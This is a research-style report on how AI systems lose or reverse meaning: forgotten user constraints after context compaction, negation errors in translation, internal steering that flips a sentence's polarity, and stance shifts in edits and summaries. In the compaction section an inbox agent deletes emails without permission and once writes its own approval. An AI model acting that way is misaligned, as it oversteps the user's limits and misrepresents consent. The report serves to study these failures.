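The summary lost the instruction in 75 sessions and kept it in 25. After compaction, the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions without the instruction (37%) and 2 of the 25 with it (8%). In one session the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails, which is close to an outright reversal.

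The 100 sessions came from only 20 separate runs, each continued with five different phrases, so the 25 sessions in which the instruction survived share five summaries. The 30% figure is therefore a rough estimate. The experiment also had no group that continued without compaction, so some of the effect could come from the length of the session.

A longer conversation alone can make a model less likely to obey a prohibition. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, found that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 of a conversation but only 33% at turn 16. It included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models Gamage compared this way were worse at following prohibitions than requirements. All the rules concerned formatting.

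Chen's experiments are better evidence that the missing rule itself matters. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long conversation without compaction, but broke it 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule. The violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

Restating the instruction did not stop the failures in the inbox experiment. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

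### Side constraints and the CONPACT test

Wang and colleagues call instructions like Yue's side constraints. These are a user's requirements or preferences about how a system carries out a task, and they apply to later responses until the user changes or withdraws them or their scope ends. Removing a side constraint leaves the goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. If a user instructs an agent, "Tell Sarah I'll be late, but show me every draft before you send it", telling Sarah is the goal and showing the drafts is the side constraint.

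To measure how often compaction loses such instructions, Wang and colleagues built a test called CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints and inserted each one into 150 long histories (50 chats, 50 sessions with tools and 50 web research sessions). In the main test, the constraint was in the first user message and began "For the rest of this session". Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and the compacted versions were on average 182 times shorter.

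OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with all of them. Retention is the share of constraints that survive.

| Summarising model and prompt | Sessions with tools | Web research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
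| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

Average retention was 17% across very different methods. Two of them write no summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns, and both retained almost nothing. The four combinations of an open model and a prompt averaged 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, averaged 50% over its two prompts. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on fewer cases with longer histories, about 220,000 tokens, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

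OpenClaw's prompt has a section for the user's constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's has only an instruction to include anything that would help to continue the task. That section probably helped in two of the three settings, but GPT-5.4-mini still lost more than nine in ten constraints in the chats. Wang and colleagues made each 100,000-token chat by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so the chats were more disjointed than most real sessions.

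Constraints also survived better when they came later. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, retention in sessions with tools rose from 36% for a constraint at the start to 80% for one at the end. Repeating an instruction can also improve retention, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

Inserting a constraint into an existing history is artificial, because the agent in that history never followed or mentioned it. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested 126 constraints that programmers had written in real requests for software changes. No method retained more than 28.6% of them, although GPT-5.4-mini was not included in this test. Even the method that keeps only the last five turns retained 17.5%, because the agents sometimes repeated a constraint while they worked.

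### Preferences, prohibitions and compliance

The 17% covers all 15 inserted constraints, so it is not a rate for lost prohibitions alone. Only five of the constraints forbid an action or disclosure, such as opening files in a confidential folder, or require approval first. Others ask for metric units or a fixed closing sentence, and losing them would be inconvenient but not dangerous. One tells the agent not to ask for confirmation before running commands, so losing it would make the agent more cautious.

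In a more direct comparison, Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 36.8% of the instructions about what the agent should not do or touch, but only 6.2% of the requirements for what it should build. They suggest that the summarising model concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that prohibitions are needed to continue correctly but not simply to continue. A test that scores only the finished program may not detect this loss.

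The losses also accumulate. In a separate test, Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, including a ban on using the internet. The first summary lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth lost 1.93, although the prompt included an instruction to keep the user's constraints. The models differed widely. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51 and never lost all three.

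CONPACT, by Wang and colleagues, mostly used multiple-choice questions to test compliance. A model received the summary and a new request, then chose between a response that followed the constraint and one that broke it. Models that had never received the constraint chose correctly about half the time, so a score of 55% after compaction means almost all the benefit of stating the constraint has gone.

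For six of the constraints, Wang and colleagues also let the model write its own response or use its tools. It complied in 32% of cases after compaction, compared with 28% when it had never received the constraint and 73% when it had the full history. When the constraint came directly after the summary, compliance was 99.7%. Compaction therefore caused most of the failures, but the model also broke the constraint in about a quarter of cases when it had the full history.

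### Keeping constraints out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to tell the summarising model to preserve every lasting constraint. Wang and colleagues tried this on the chats. Retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most constraints were still lost.

Their own remedy keeps constraints in a list separate from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even if the user had moved on to something unrelated. It adds any new constraint to the list, and after compaction the software attaches the whole list to the summary.

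| Type of session | Average retention in summaries | Retention in the list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tools | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Web research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

These figures cover only the inserted constraints and the multiple-choice questions. Retention was lowest, at 88.2%, for constraints on what the agent may do, such as asking for approval before acting. Retention measures only whether the right constraint is on the list, so an extractor could score well while adding instructions the user meant for a single reply. The extractor adds constraints and skips duplicates, so a prohibition the user has since lifted could stay on the list and stop the agent from doing permitted work.

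Even a perfect list would only remind the agent of the rule. In the inbox experiment, the agent still made unauthorised deletions in 13 of 100 sessions when the instruction was restated, because the deletion tool ran whenever the agent called it. A tool that required the user's approval for each deletion would have prevented these deletions whatever the summary contained.

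## Negation in machine translation

A translation should render every sentence of its source, so a checker can compare each negated statement with its counterpart. This makes negation errors easier to count in translations than in summaries, and researchers were counting them before language models took over much of the translation work. The older results come from neural machine translation systems, which are trained only to translate, using millions of sentences paired with human translations. These results show what used to go wrong but are a poor guide to the error rates of today's models.

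### Systems of 2018 and 2019

Hossain and colleagues studied the systems entered in two annual translation contests, in 17 combinations of language and direction, and described four kinds of negation error. In an omission, the system leaves out the negation cue, as in the Turkish sentence about candidates for office. In what they call a reversal, the translation has the opposite meaning in some subtler way, as in the Lithuanian court report. A system can also get the scope wrong, as when a Finnish sentence meaning "The reason is not the Last Judgment" became "The last judgment is not the reason". Or it can mistranslate the thing that is negated, as when a German sentence about no exchange of personal data became one about no exchange of personnel.

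The Turkish and Lithuanian errors are reversals as defined here. The Finnish error mainly changes the emphasis, and the German one keeps the denial but applies it to the wrong thing.

Hossain and colleagues measured how negation affected translation quality using human judges' scores, adjusted for how strict each judge was. For each translation direction, they compared the best system's score on negated sentences with its score on all sentences. The score on negated sentences was 69% lower for Turkish into English, 66% lower for English into Turkish and 60% lower for Lithuanian into English. It was higher for Finnish, Chinese and Kazakh.

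Some of these losses look bigger as percentages than they were. The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how much a judge's scores usually vary. The Turkish–English system averaged only 0.045 on all sentences, so its fall to 0.014 on negated sentences was tiny. English into Turkish fell from 0.277 to 0.094, a more meaningful loss. Negation also changed how systems ranked. Among 13 Russian–English systems in 2019, one ranked sixth on all sentences and last on the negated ones.

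Hossain and colleagues then read translations into English from five languages and marked each negated sentence where the system got the negation badly wrong.

| Source language | How it usually negates a verb | Negated sentences | With a negation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Suffix inside the verb | 460 | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian | Prefix on the verb | 164 | 11.0% |
| Russian | Separate word before the verb | 218 | 8.3% |
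| German | Separate word before or after the verb | 281 | 7.5% |
| Finnish | Separate negative verb | 185 | 2.7% |

These rates are upper limits for reversals because they include all kinds of negation error. Hossain and colleagues remarked that outright contradictions were rare, but did not count them.

### What can go wrong in different languages

In Turkish, "I have not forgotten" is one word, *unutmadım*, and only the syllable *ma* makes it negative. The syllable changes form to suit its surroundings and sits between the verb stem and the endings for tense and person. A system that misreads it can produce a fluent English sentence with no "not". Finnish has a negative verb, *ei*, which changes only with the subject. Hossain and colleagues found an easily identifiable negation cue in 175 of the 185 Finnish sentences and suggested that this clarity explains the low error rate.

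Apart from Finnish, the languages that negate most like English had the fewest negation errors, but five languages are a small sample. Turkish into English also had the lowest human scores of any direction, so some of its negation errors may have come from a weak system.

French negation usually has two parts that surround the verb, as in *Le public n'applaudit pas l'orchestre* ("The audience does not applaud the orchestra"). The first part, *ne*, is an unreliable cue by itself. *Avant qu'il ne parte* means "before he leaves", so a system that treats every *ne* as a negation will add one that is not in the source.

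Russian sometimes requires two negative words where standard English has one. The Russian for "There was nothing I could do" is, word for word, "I nothing not could do". A system that carried both negatives into English would produce "I could not do nothing", which means the opposite.

Chinese usually marks negation with the single character *bu*, placed directly before the word it negates. A language model's tokeniser may combine the two into one token, so there is not always a separate "not" to translate. English often has a single negative word for the combination. For example, *bu xing*, literally "not fortunate", can become "unfortunately", where only the prefix "un-" marks the negation.

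The scope of negation can differ between two languages even when their words match. In English, "The policy does not cover fire and theft" can mean that it covers neither or only that it does not cover both. According to work that Hossain and colleagues cite, the same construction in Hungarian, Russian or Italian can only mean "neither". A literal translation from English may therefore mean "neither" where the writer meant "not both".

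### Dropped cues and rephrased training data

The clearest evidence that neural systems tended to drop negation comes from *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained their own systems to translate between English and German and between English and Chinese, then checked several hundred negations by hand. The systems translated 95.7% of negations correctly from English into German, 94.8% from German into English, 93.4% from English into Chinese and 91.7% from Chinese into English.

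Dropping the negation cue was the most common error in every direction except German into English, where the system translated all the cues but sometimes mistranslated the negated verb. Older statistical systems, which pieced translations together from short phrases, had mostly put the negation in the wrong place. In the neural systems, misplaced negation accounted for less than 1% of cases.

In one Chinese sentence, the character *bu* ("not") was missing from *bu xing* ("unfortunately"), so "Unhappily, Murillo heard of" became "fortunately, Murillo knew that". In another case, the system translated "spare no expense" into Chinese that means "not spend money to buy". The source and the output each contain a negation cue, so merely counting cues would miss the reversal.

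Tang and colleagues also gave each system a source sentence with two translations, one by a person and one identical except for an added or deleted negation, and checked which the system rated as more probable. From English into Chinese, the system rated the human version higher 99.0% of the time when the other version added a negation, but only 92.1% of the time when it deleted one. The German results showed the same pattern, so the systems were more likely to favour a translation that wrongly dropped a negation than one that wrongly added one.

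A translation system might drop a negation because the part that writes the translation never receives the information that the source was negated. Tang and colleagues measured how much information reached that part from each negation cue, and found almost no relation between that amount and whether the system dropped the cue. The measurement therefore could not explain dropped negations or help detect them.

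Translators often express a negated phrase affirmatively, for instance by writing "spend" for a Chinese phrase that means "not spare". The translation is correct, but it leaves the Chinese negation without an English counterpart in the training data. Tang and colleagues estimated that 17.4% of 24.7 million Chinese–English training sentence pairs had a negation cue on one side only, nearly always the Chinese side. They suggested that such pairs weaken the link between the cues in the two languages, so that the system sometimes omits a negation without rephrasing the sentence to compensate.

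The estimate is rough because Tang and colleagues searched for a short list of words and characters. When they checked 100 pairs by hand, 30 were in the wrong class. Some Chinese words contain a negative character without being negative, such as *nan fei* ("South Africa"). Tang and colleagues proposed removing mismatched pairs from the training data but did not train a system on the filtered data, so it remains unclear whether rephrasing causes dropped negations.

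### Six open models in 2026

Today's general language models seem to handle plain negation much better. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, tested six models that anyone can download: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models are small by current standards, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The instruction was to translate the sentence and output nothing else.

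The main test used minimal pairs in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". The models translated the English sentences into Vietnamese and the others into English. A program searched each translation for an explicit negation marker such as "not". The table shows how many of 100 negated sentences passed this check.

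| Model | From English | From Vietnamese | From French | From Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 100 | 99 | 99 | 89 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 97 | 93 | 100 | 88 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100 | 97 | 100 | 96 |

Most translation directions were close to perfect, but the models appeared to fail on 49 of the 600 translations from Chinese. Nguyen and colleagues read those 49 and found that 44 (89.8%) expressed the negation with an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "rarely" for "not often" or "unclear" for "not clear", which the program could not recognise as negation. That leaves five possible failures, or 0.8% of the translations. Some of the 44, such as "dissatisfied" for "not satisfied", may be stronger than the source, but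 they did not reverse it.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a harder test from FLORES-200, a widely used set of sentences translated into many languages. They used OpenAI models to add a negation to ordinary informative sentences, such as "Schneider did not testify via videolink from a USAF base in his homeland." Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, then judged whether the main clause of each translation was affirmative or negated. All six models tested preserved the polarity of at least 97% of sentences when translating from English and 93% when translating into English. They preserved it slightly less often for negated sentences than for affirmative ones.

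If a model got 3% of negated sentences wrong and the errors were independent, a document with 20 such sentences would have a 46% chance of containing at least one error. However, the judge also counted a translation as a failure if it omitted the main clause or left its polarity unclear, so not all the measured failures are reversals.

In a related task in the same study, the judge disagreed with human checkers in 6.3% of cases, a rate almost as high as the worst failure rate it reported. Differences of a few points between models or languages are therefore not very informative.

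Even the harder test was quite easy. Nguyen and colleagues started with 1,012 sentences and kept 216, and their filters removed many of the difficult cases:

- They excluded sentences with verbs such as "think" and "believe", where the position of "not" can be misleading.
- They rejected negations with an ambiguous scope that other languages would express differently.
- They used only the plainest negation in each language and left out words such as "never".
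- They kept a sentence only if the negation worked in all four languages.

The sentences were also at most 30 words long in English, and the models translated them one at a time. Translating a legal clause with two exceptions and a double negative would have been a very different test. The results cannot be used to measure how much translation has improved since 2021, because Tang and colleagues used different sentences, many from Sherlock Holmes stories, and counted mistranslated verbs as errors.

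### Flipping polarity inside a model

Nguyen and colleagues mainly wanted to know how models represent negation internally. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. If the models store negation consistently, the activations of a negated sentence should differ from those of its affirmative version in a consistent way.

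To find this difference, they took 150 minimal pairs in one language and recorded the activations at the verb. They subtracted the activation for each affirmative sentence from the one for its negated twin, then averaged the results:

d = average of (h₋ − h₊)

Here h₋ is the activation in the negated sentence, h₊ is the activation in the affirmative one, and d is the direction that leads from affirmation to denial. While the model was translating a new sentence, they changed the activations of the source sentence at a single layer:

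h′ = h + αd

In this technique, called activation steering, the number α sets the strength of the change. A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. The input text stays the same.

Adding d put a negation into 60% to 99% of the translations of affirmative sentences, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it removed the negation from 74.5% to 100% of the translations of negated sentences. Nguyen and colleagues counted a flip only if the translation was in the right language, did not degenerate into repetition and otherwise kept its content. Human checkers agreed with 96.5% of the automatic verdicts on one model's short sentences.

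Random directions of the same size never added a negation and removed one in at most 8% of cases, so the result does not come from disturbing the model in general. Tang and colleagues had found a similar bias in older systems, which were also more likely to lose a negation than to insert one.

Nguyen and colleagues applied a direction taken from English sentences to Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian sentences. In three of the models, it flipped at least 85% of the sentences, but for one combination of model and language it added a negation only 48% of the time. The models therefore seem to represent negation in much the same way across languages, even though the languages express it with different words in different places.

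Subtracting the direction also affected negations that didn't use the word "not". One model translated a Chinese sentence as "We are unwilling to participate in the discussion", but wrote "We want to participate in the discussion" when the direction was subtracted. This kind of reversal happened in 30 of the 44 translations with antonyms or negative prefixes. In at least some cases, then, the direction corresponds to negative meaning rather than to a particular word.

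Nguyen and colleagues achieved even more precise control using sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into thousands of simpler components. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, changing a single component flipped at least 91% of the short sentences in each language. This component was active mainly on negation words such as "not", *không* and *pas*.

These experiments show that a small internal change can reverse the meaning of a translation while leaving the rest of it intact, so the output looks like a silent reversal. They do not show why reversals happen in normal use. Nobody has checked whether this internal signal is weak when a model drops a negation by itself, and the six models did so too rarely to test this easily. The experiments also covered only explicit words such as "not", so it is unknown whether the same direction controls negation in sentences that begin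 with "un-" words or use verbs such as "fail" and "lack".

### Hospital discharge instructions

Hossain, Tang, Nguyen and their colleagues counted negation errors separately from other errors, but mostly in isolated sentences. Studies of real documents have usually counted serious errors of every kind together. This matters for hospital discharge instructions, for example, because they often contain prohibitions, and reversing one could injure a patient.

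Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, divided 34 discharge instructions that a Seattle children's hospital had given to patients into 148 sections. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages. Other professional translators then scored the translations without knowing which were the machine's. An error was "clinically impactful" if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

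| Language | Sections with such an error, AI | Sections with such an error, professional | Whole instructions with one, AI | Whole instructions with one, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Martos and colleagues did not report how many of these errors involved negation. None of their published examples is a dropped "not". In one, the system omitted an instruction to take rescue medication, and in another it turned "changes in sensation" into "changes in poetry". The 92% for Somali is therefore not a rate of reversals.

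The errors were probably easier to notice in the Somali translations, which scored 2.08 out of 5 for fluency, than in the Spanish ones, which scored 3.82. The poor fluency of the Somali text would have given readers good reason to distrust it, although a reversed instruction would also be more likely there.

The Microsoft product is a neural translation system, not a general language model, so the table cannot show how well a current language model would translate into Somali. The hospital's staff had compared the two types of system on two instructions per language and preferred the dedicated translation system, partly because they worried that a language model would invent content.

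Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested a language model, but only on translation into Spanish. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, translated 100 instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for emergency patients. Two Spanish-speaking doctors and two medical interpreters reviewed the translations. Average scores were between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5 in every category. Only one translation scored low enough to require further review, because of its word for "concussion", and the reviewers eventually accepted it.

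They did not count negation errors either. A reversed instruction should have scored badly for meaning, so the reviewers probably noticed no reversals in the 100 documents. Even if they would have caught every reversal, finding none in 100 documents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% of documents. People find negations hard to check, so the real upper limit is somewhat higher.

### Where tests of negation are missing

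Recent tests of translation systems often have no separate score for negation. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) wrote 465 difficult English–Russian test items in the style of exercises for student translators. The ten systems they compared, including Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, passed about 90% of the items on average. The items fall into 13 categories, such as idioms, false friends and verb tenses, none of which is negation.

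Some of the items contain a "not", such as a sentence about someone whose expertise was "not as extensive" as an employer had hoped. A system that reversed the negation would presumably fail the item, but the failure would count as a comparison error. The published scores therefore cannot show whether any of the ten systems reversed a negation.

The gap is wider for languages with little written material online. Over a million people in Namibia and Angola speak Oshiwambo, a group of closely related Bantu languages. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, found that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not offer it. Leading language models will produce text that looks like Oshiwambo when asked, but no published benchmark measures its quality. Someone who uses a chatbot to translate a clinic's instructions into Oshiwambo therefore cannot look up how often it makes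 errors, including errors in negation.

Küpers plans a test of 600 items in Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, the two written forms of Oshiwambo. Thirty items will cover negation, including double negatives and ambiguous scope. About nine of these will be in the part that developers agree not to look at while they build their systems. With nine items, a single error changes the negation score by 11 percentage points. The test should therefore expose a system that usually gets negation wrong, but it could easily miss one that reverses one statement in twenty.

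## Changes of stance in paraphrasing and editing

A language model asked to correct an essay's grammar can also change its argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The researchers told Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, to revise the essay for grammar. Haiku kept the conclusion that America was not ready but changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's comparison.

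### The logic of the edited sentence

Let B stand for the weight of the benefits and D for the weight of the drawbacks. The two reasons are then:

- the student's: not (B > D), so B ≤ D;
- the model's: not (D > B), so D ≤ B.

The original and edited claims can both be true only if the benefits and drawbacks are exactly equal. Hardly anyone who writes "do not outweigh" means an exact tie, and the student was arguing against the cars. The claims therefore contradict each other by de Marneffe and colleagues' test, and the edit reversed the student's reason.

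The edit also broke the argument. The student assumed, without saying so, that America is ready for the cars only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. The original premise, that the benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks, implies that it is not ready. The edited premise, that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, implies this only if the two are equal. If the benefits are greater, the student's assumption gives no reason to wait. The edited passage therefore uses a point in favour of the cars as the reason for not having them yet, and a careful reader could notice the problem without seeing the original.

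The edit also made changes unrelated to grammar. It dropped "perhaps", which made the conclusion firmer, and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently. The essay's overall position, that America is not ready, did not change. The model swapped the two things being compared but kept both uses of "not", so counting negation cues would again have missed the reversal.

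### Reversed, neutralised and softened stances

A rewrite can change a writer's stance in several ways. The examples below are invented rewrites of the sentence "The city should not build the airport."

| Change | Output | What happens to the stance |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | The city should build the airport. | It becomes the opposite. |
| Neutralised | There are good arguments for and against the airport. | A reader can no longer tell which side the writer is on. |
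| Softened | The city should perhaps not build the airport yet. | The writer is on the same side but less firmly. |
| Strengthened | Building the airport would be a disaster for the city. | The writer is on the same side but more firmly. |

Only the first output is a reversal, though a politician or a reviewer might object just as strongly to the others. Most studies of stance and tone count several of these changes together, so their headline figures are a poor measure of reversals alone.

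### An experiment with 100 writers

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model generate less than 40% of their text or none, and the other 27 were heavy users. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral.

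The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote without a model. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the people without a model had written neutral essays, about 68% of the heavy users would have. The paper's introduction describes the result as a 70% change in stance from for or against to neutral, which could wrongly suggest that 70% of the essays changed sides.

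Participants were randomly assigned access to the model, but those with access decided how heavily to use it. People without a strong opinion about money may be more likely to write a neutral essay and also more willing to let a model write it. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would have avoided this problem, but the 68.9% figure comes from comparing only the heavy users with the 45. The questionnaire participants filled in beforehand covered their attitudes to AI and writing, not their views on money, so there is also no way to check whether anyone's essay departed from what they believed.

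Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with the result. This is consistent with the model neutralising some opinions, but it is not evidence of reversals, because a neutral essay takes neither side and many of the heavy users had no finished text for the model to reverse.

### 86 essays and five editing instructions

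Abdulhai and colleagues studied editing using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had received an expert's comments and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, all small models from 2024 and 2025. This let them compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

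Each model worked under five instructions: revise the essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand its ideas. Despite its name, the "minimal" instruction told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so the large changes that followed do not show that models ignore requests for small ones.

The grammar instruction is a fairer test, but some of the expert's comments concerned the essay's claims and evidence, so a model that received them with the instruction had some reason to change the content. On one measure of how far an edit moved an essay, grammar edits without the comments scored 0.010 to 0.013. With the comments, Gemini scored 0.033 and GPT-5-mini 0.042, about three times as much. An expert's comment may therefore have contributed to the sentence about benefits and drawbacks.

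That measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar when the texts have similar content. The students' own revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly and in many directions, while the models' edits shifted them further and mostly in the same direction. This is good evidence that the models changed the essays more than the writers would have and made them more alike.

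The shift in the essays' embeddings is not evidence that the models changed which side the essays were on. The models also used many more adjectives and far fewer pronouns, and a more formal style can shift an embedding without any change of opinion. Embeddings are often insensitive to negation too, so reversing a sentence may hardly change an essay's embedding.

Counts of emotional words are similarly weak evidence of a change in stance, because a count does not show whether the writer affirms or denies what a word describes. "The cars are safe" and "The cars are not safe" both contain "safe". In general revisions, the models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and words associated with trust by 17% to 53%, while the students' own revisions mostly changed such counts by less than 5%. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the models were describing self-driving cars more optimistically,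 but negative words also increased, by 24% to 38%.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed the writer's conclusion and moved essays towards support for self-driving cars, but they give examples, not a count of essays that changed sides. In one example, the student listed four objections before concluding that the benefits outweighed them. GPT-5-mini reduced the objections to an admission that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation. The student already favoured the cars, so the edit strengthened the stance rather than reversing it.

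The paper also compares peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference. It covers about 9,000 papers that each had one review written by a person and one that detection software attributed to a model. The average score was 4.43 in the models' reviews and 4.13 in the human reviews. This difference of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10 suggests slightly milder verdicts, though the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. No one can tell whether a model reversed any reviewer's opinion, because there is no record of what the reviewers thought before they used one.

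### Rewriting arguments

Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, studied edits that make online arguments less abusive, less emotional or easier to understand. They observed that models tend to make many scattered changes and noticeably alter the meaning, while people make self-contained changes that preserve it.

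Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to suggest edits that a user can accept or reject one at a time. The training rewarded an edit if the new sentence was fluent, stayed close in meaning to the old one and changed words in a pattern typical of human editors. It also rewarded edits that made the whole argument more appropriate. In automatic and human evaluations, the model's suggestions were more like human edits than those of earlier systems.

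Separate suggestions should make reversals easier to spot, because the user can compare one old sentence with one new one. But the training does not rule reversals out. It used embeddings to measure closeness in meaning, with a cutoff low enough for 99% of a large collection of human edits to pass, including edits that people had labelled as changing the meaning.

Some rewriting changes the tone on purpose. In positive reframing, a task that researchers introduced in 2022, a system rewrites a gloomy statement in a hopeful way without contradicting it, so by definition it does not reverse the statement. For example, "I failed my driving test" can become "Now I know what to practise", but not "My driving test went well". Reframing becomes a problem when the user did not ask for it, such as when a grammar checker makes a complaint sound cheerful.

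Other studies of rewriting measure changes in how a text is written rather than in the position it takes. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that models change the "narrative stance" of personal stories, meaning how narrators present themselves and their experiences. The rewritten stories had fewer first-person words and fewer contractions, so "I can't stop crying" might become "I cannot stop crying", which sounds more distant but means the same thing. *CLEAR* (2025), an evaluation of how models rewrite arguments, includes measures of style such as word length and the number of changes to sentences.

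### Sentiment changes in summaries

Summaries can also change how positive or negative a text sounds. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that summaries changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases, averaged over the models they tested. They used a language model to label each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and counted any difference between the two labels as a change, which is a broad definition.

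In an earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. The average rate of change was 21.86%. Only 1.45% of all summaries went from positive to negative or from negative to positive, about one in 15 of the changes. The rest of the changes were to or from neutral.

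| Model | Reviews: any change | Reviews: positive to negative or the reverse | Interviews: any change | Interviews: positive to negative or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 1.6% | 24.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 14.5% | 2.1% | 21.9% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 14.9% | 2.6% | 22.1% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 4.0% | 26.2% | 0.8% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and three of them are very small, so the rates are now mostly of historical interest.

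Some of the counted changes look like faithful summaries. In one example, a customer praised a Samsung tablet at length, then complained about its storage, speakers and battery and said they had decided to return it. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentioned the customisation options and apps, listed several of the faults and included the decision to return the tablet. The classifier labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the summary counted as a change, even though it correctly reported the customer's negative verdict.

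A sentence's sentiment can also be the opposite of its stance. "I am delighted that the council rejected the airport" is positive in tone but opposes the airport. A summary that read "The writer is delighted with the airport" would reverse the stance but keep the positive sentiment, so this method would not count it.

A change in sentiment can affect what people do. In the published version of their study, Alessa and colleagues found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. A summary can have this effect by leaving out complaints, without contradicting anything the customer wrote.

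### Reworded claims and disagreement over meaning

Small changes to a scientific claim can matter a great deal, but people do not always agree on whether they alter its meaning. Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, had the open model gpt-oss-120b reword claims from scientific papers. Some prompts asked for better grammar or a more natural style, and others asked for a more cautious or more impressive version. In a separate test, the model inserted a single word, such as "approximately" or "noteworthy". All the prompts told the model not to change the facts.

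Four language researchers, all of whom co-wrote the paper, then compared 282 reworded claims with their originals. They considered the meaning unchanged in 81.8% of their 391 judgements.

| Kind of rewording | Judgements that the meaning was unchanged |
|---|---|
| More impressive to reviewers | 74.5% |
| More cautious | 78.1% |
| One cautious word inserted | 84.5% |
| One decorative word inserted | 90.0% |

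The figures for cautious rewording are probably too favourable, because before drawing the sample Wu and colleagues excluded claims in which the model had put a hedging word just before a number or comparison. These made up 26.3% of the claims in the cautious rewrites.

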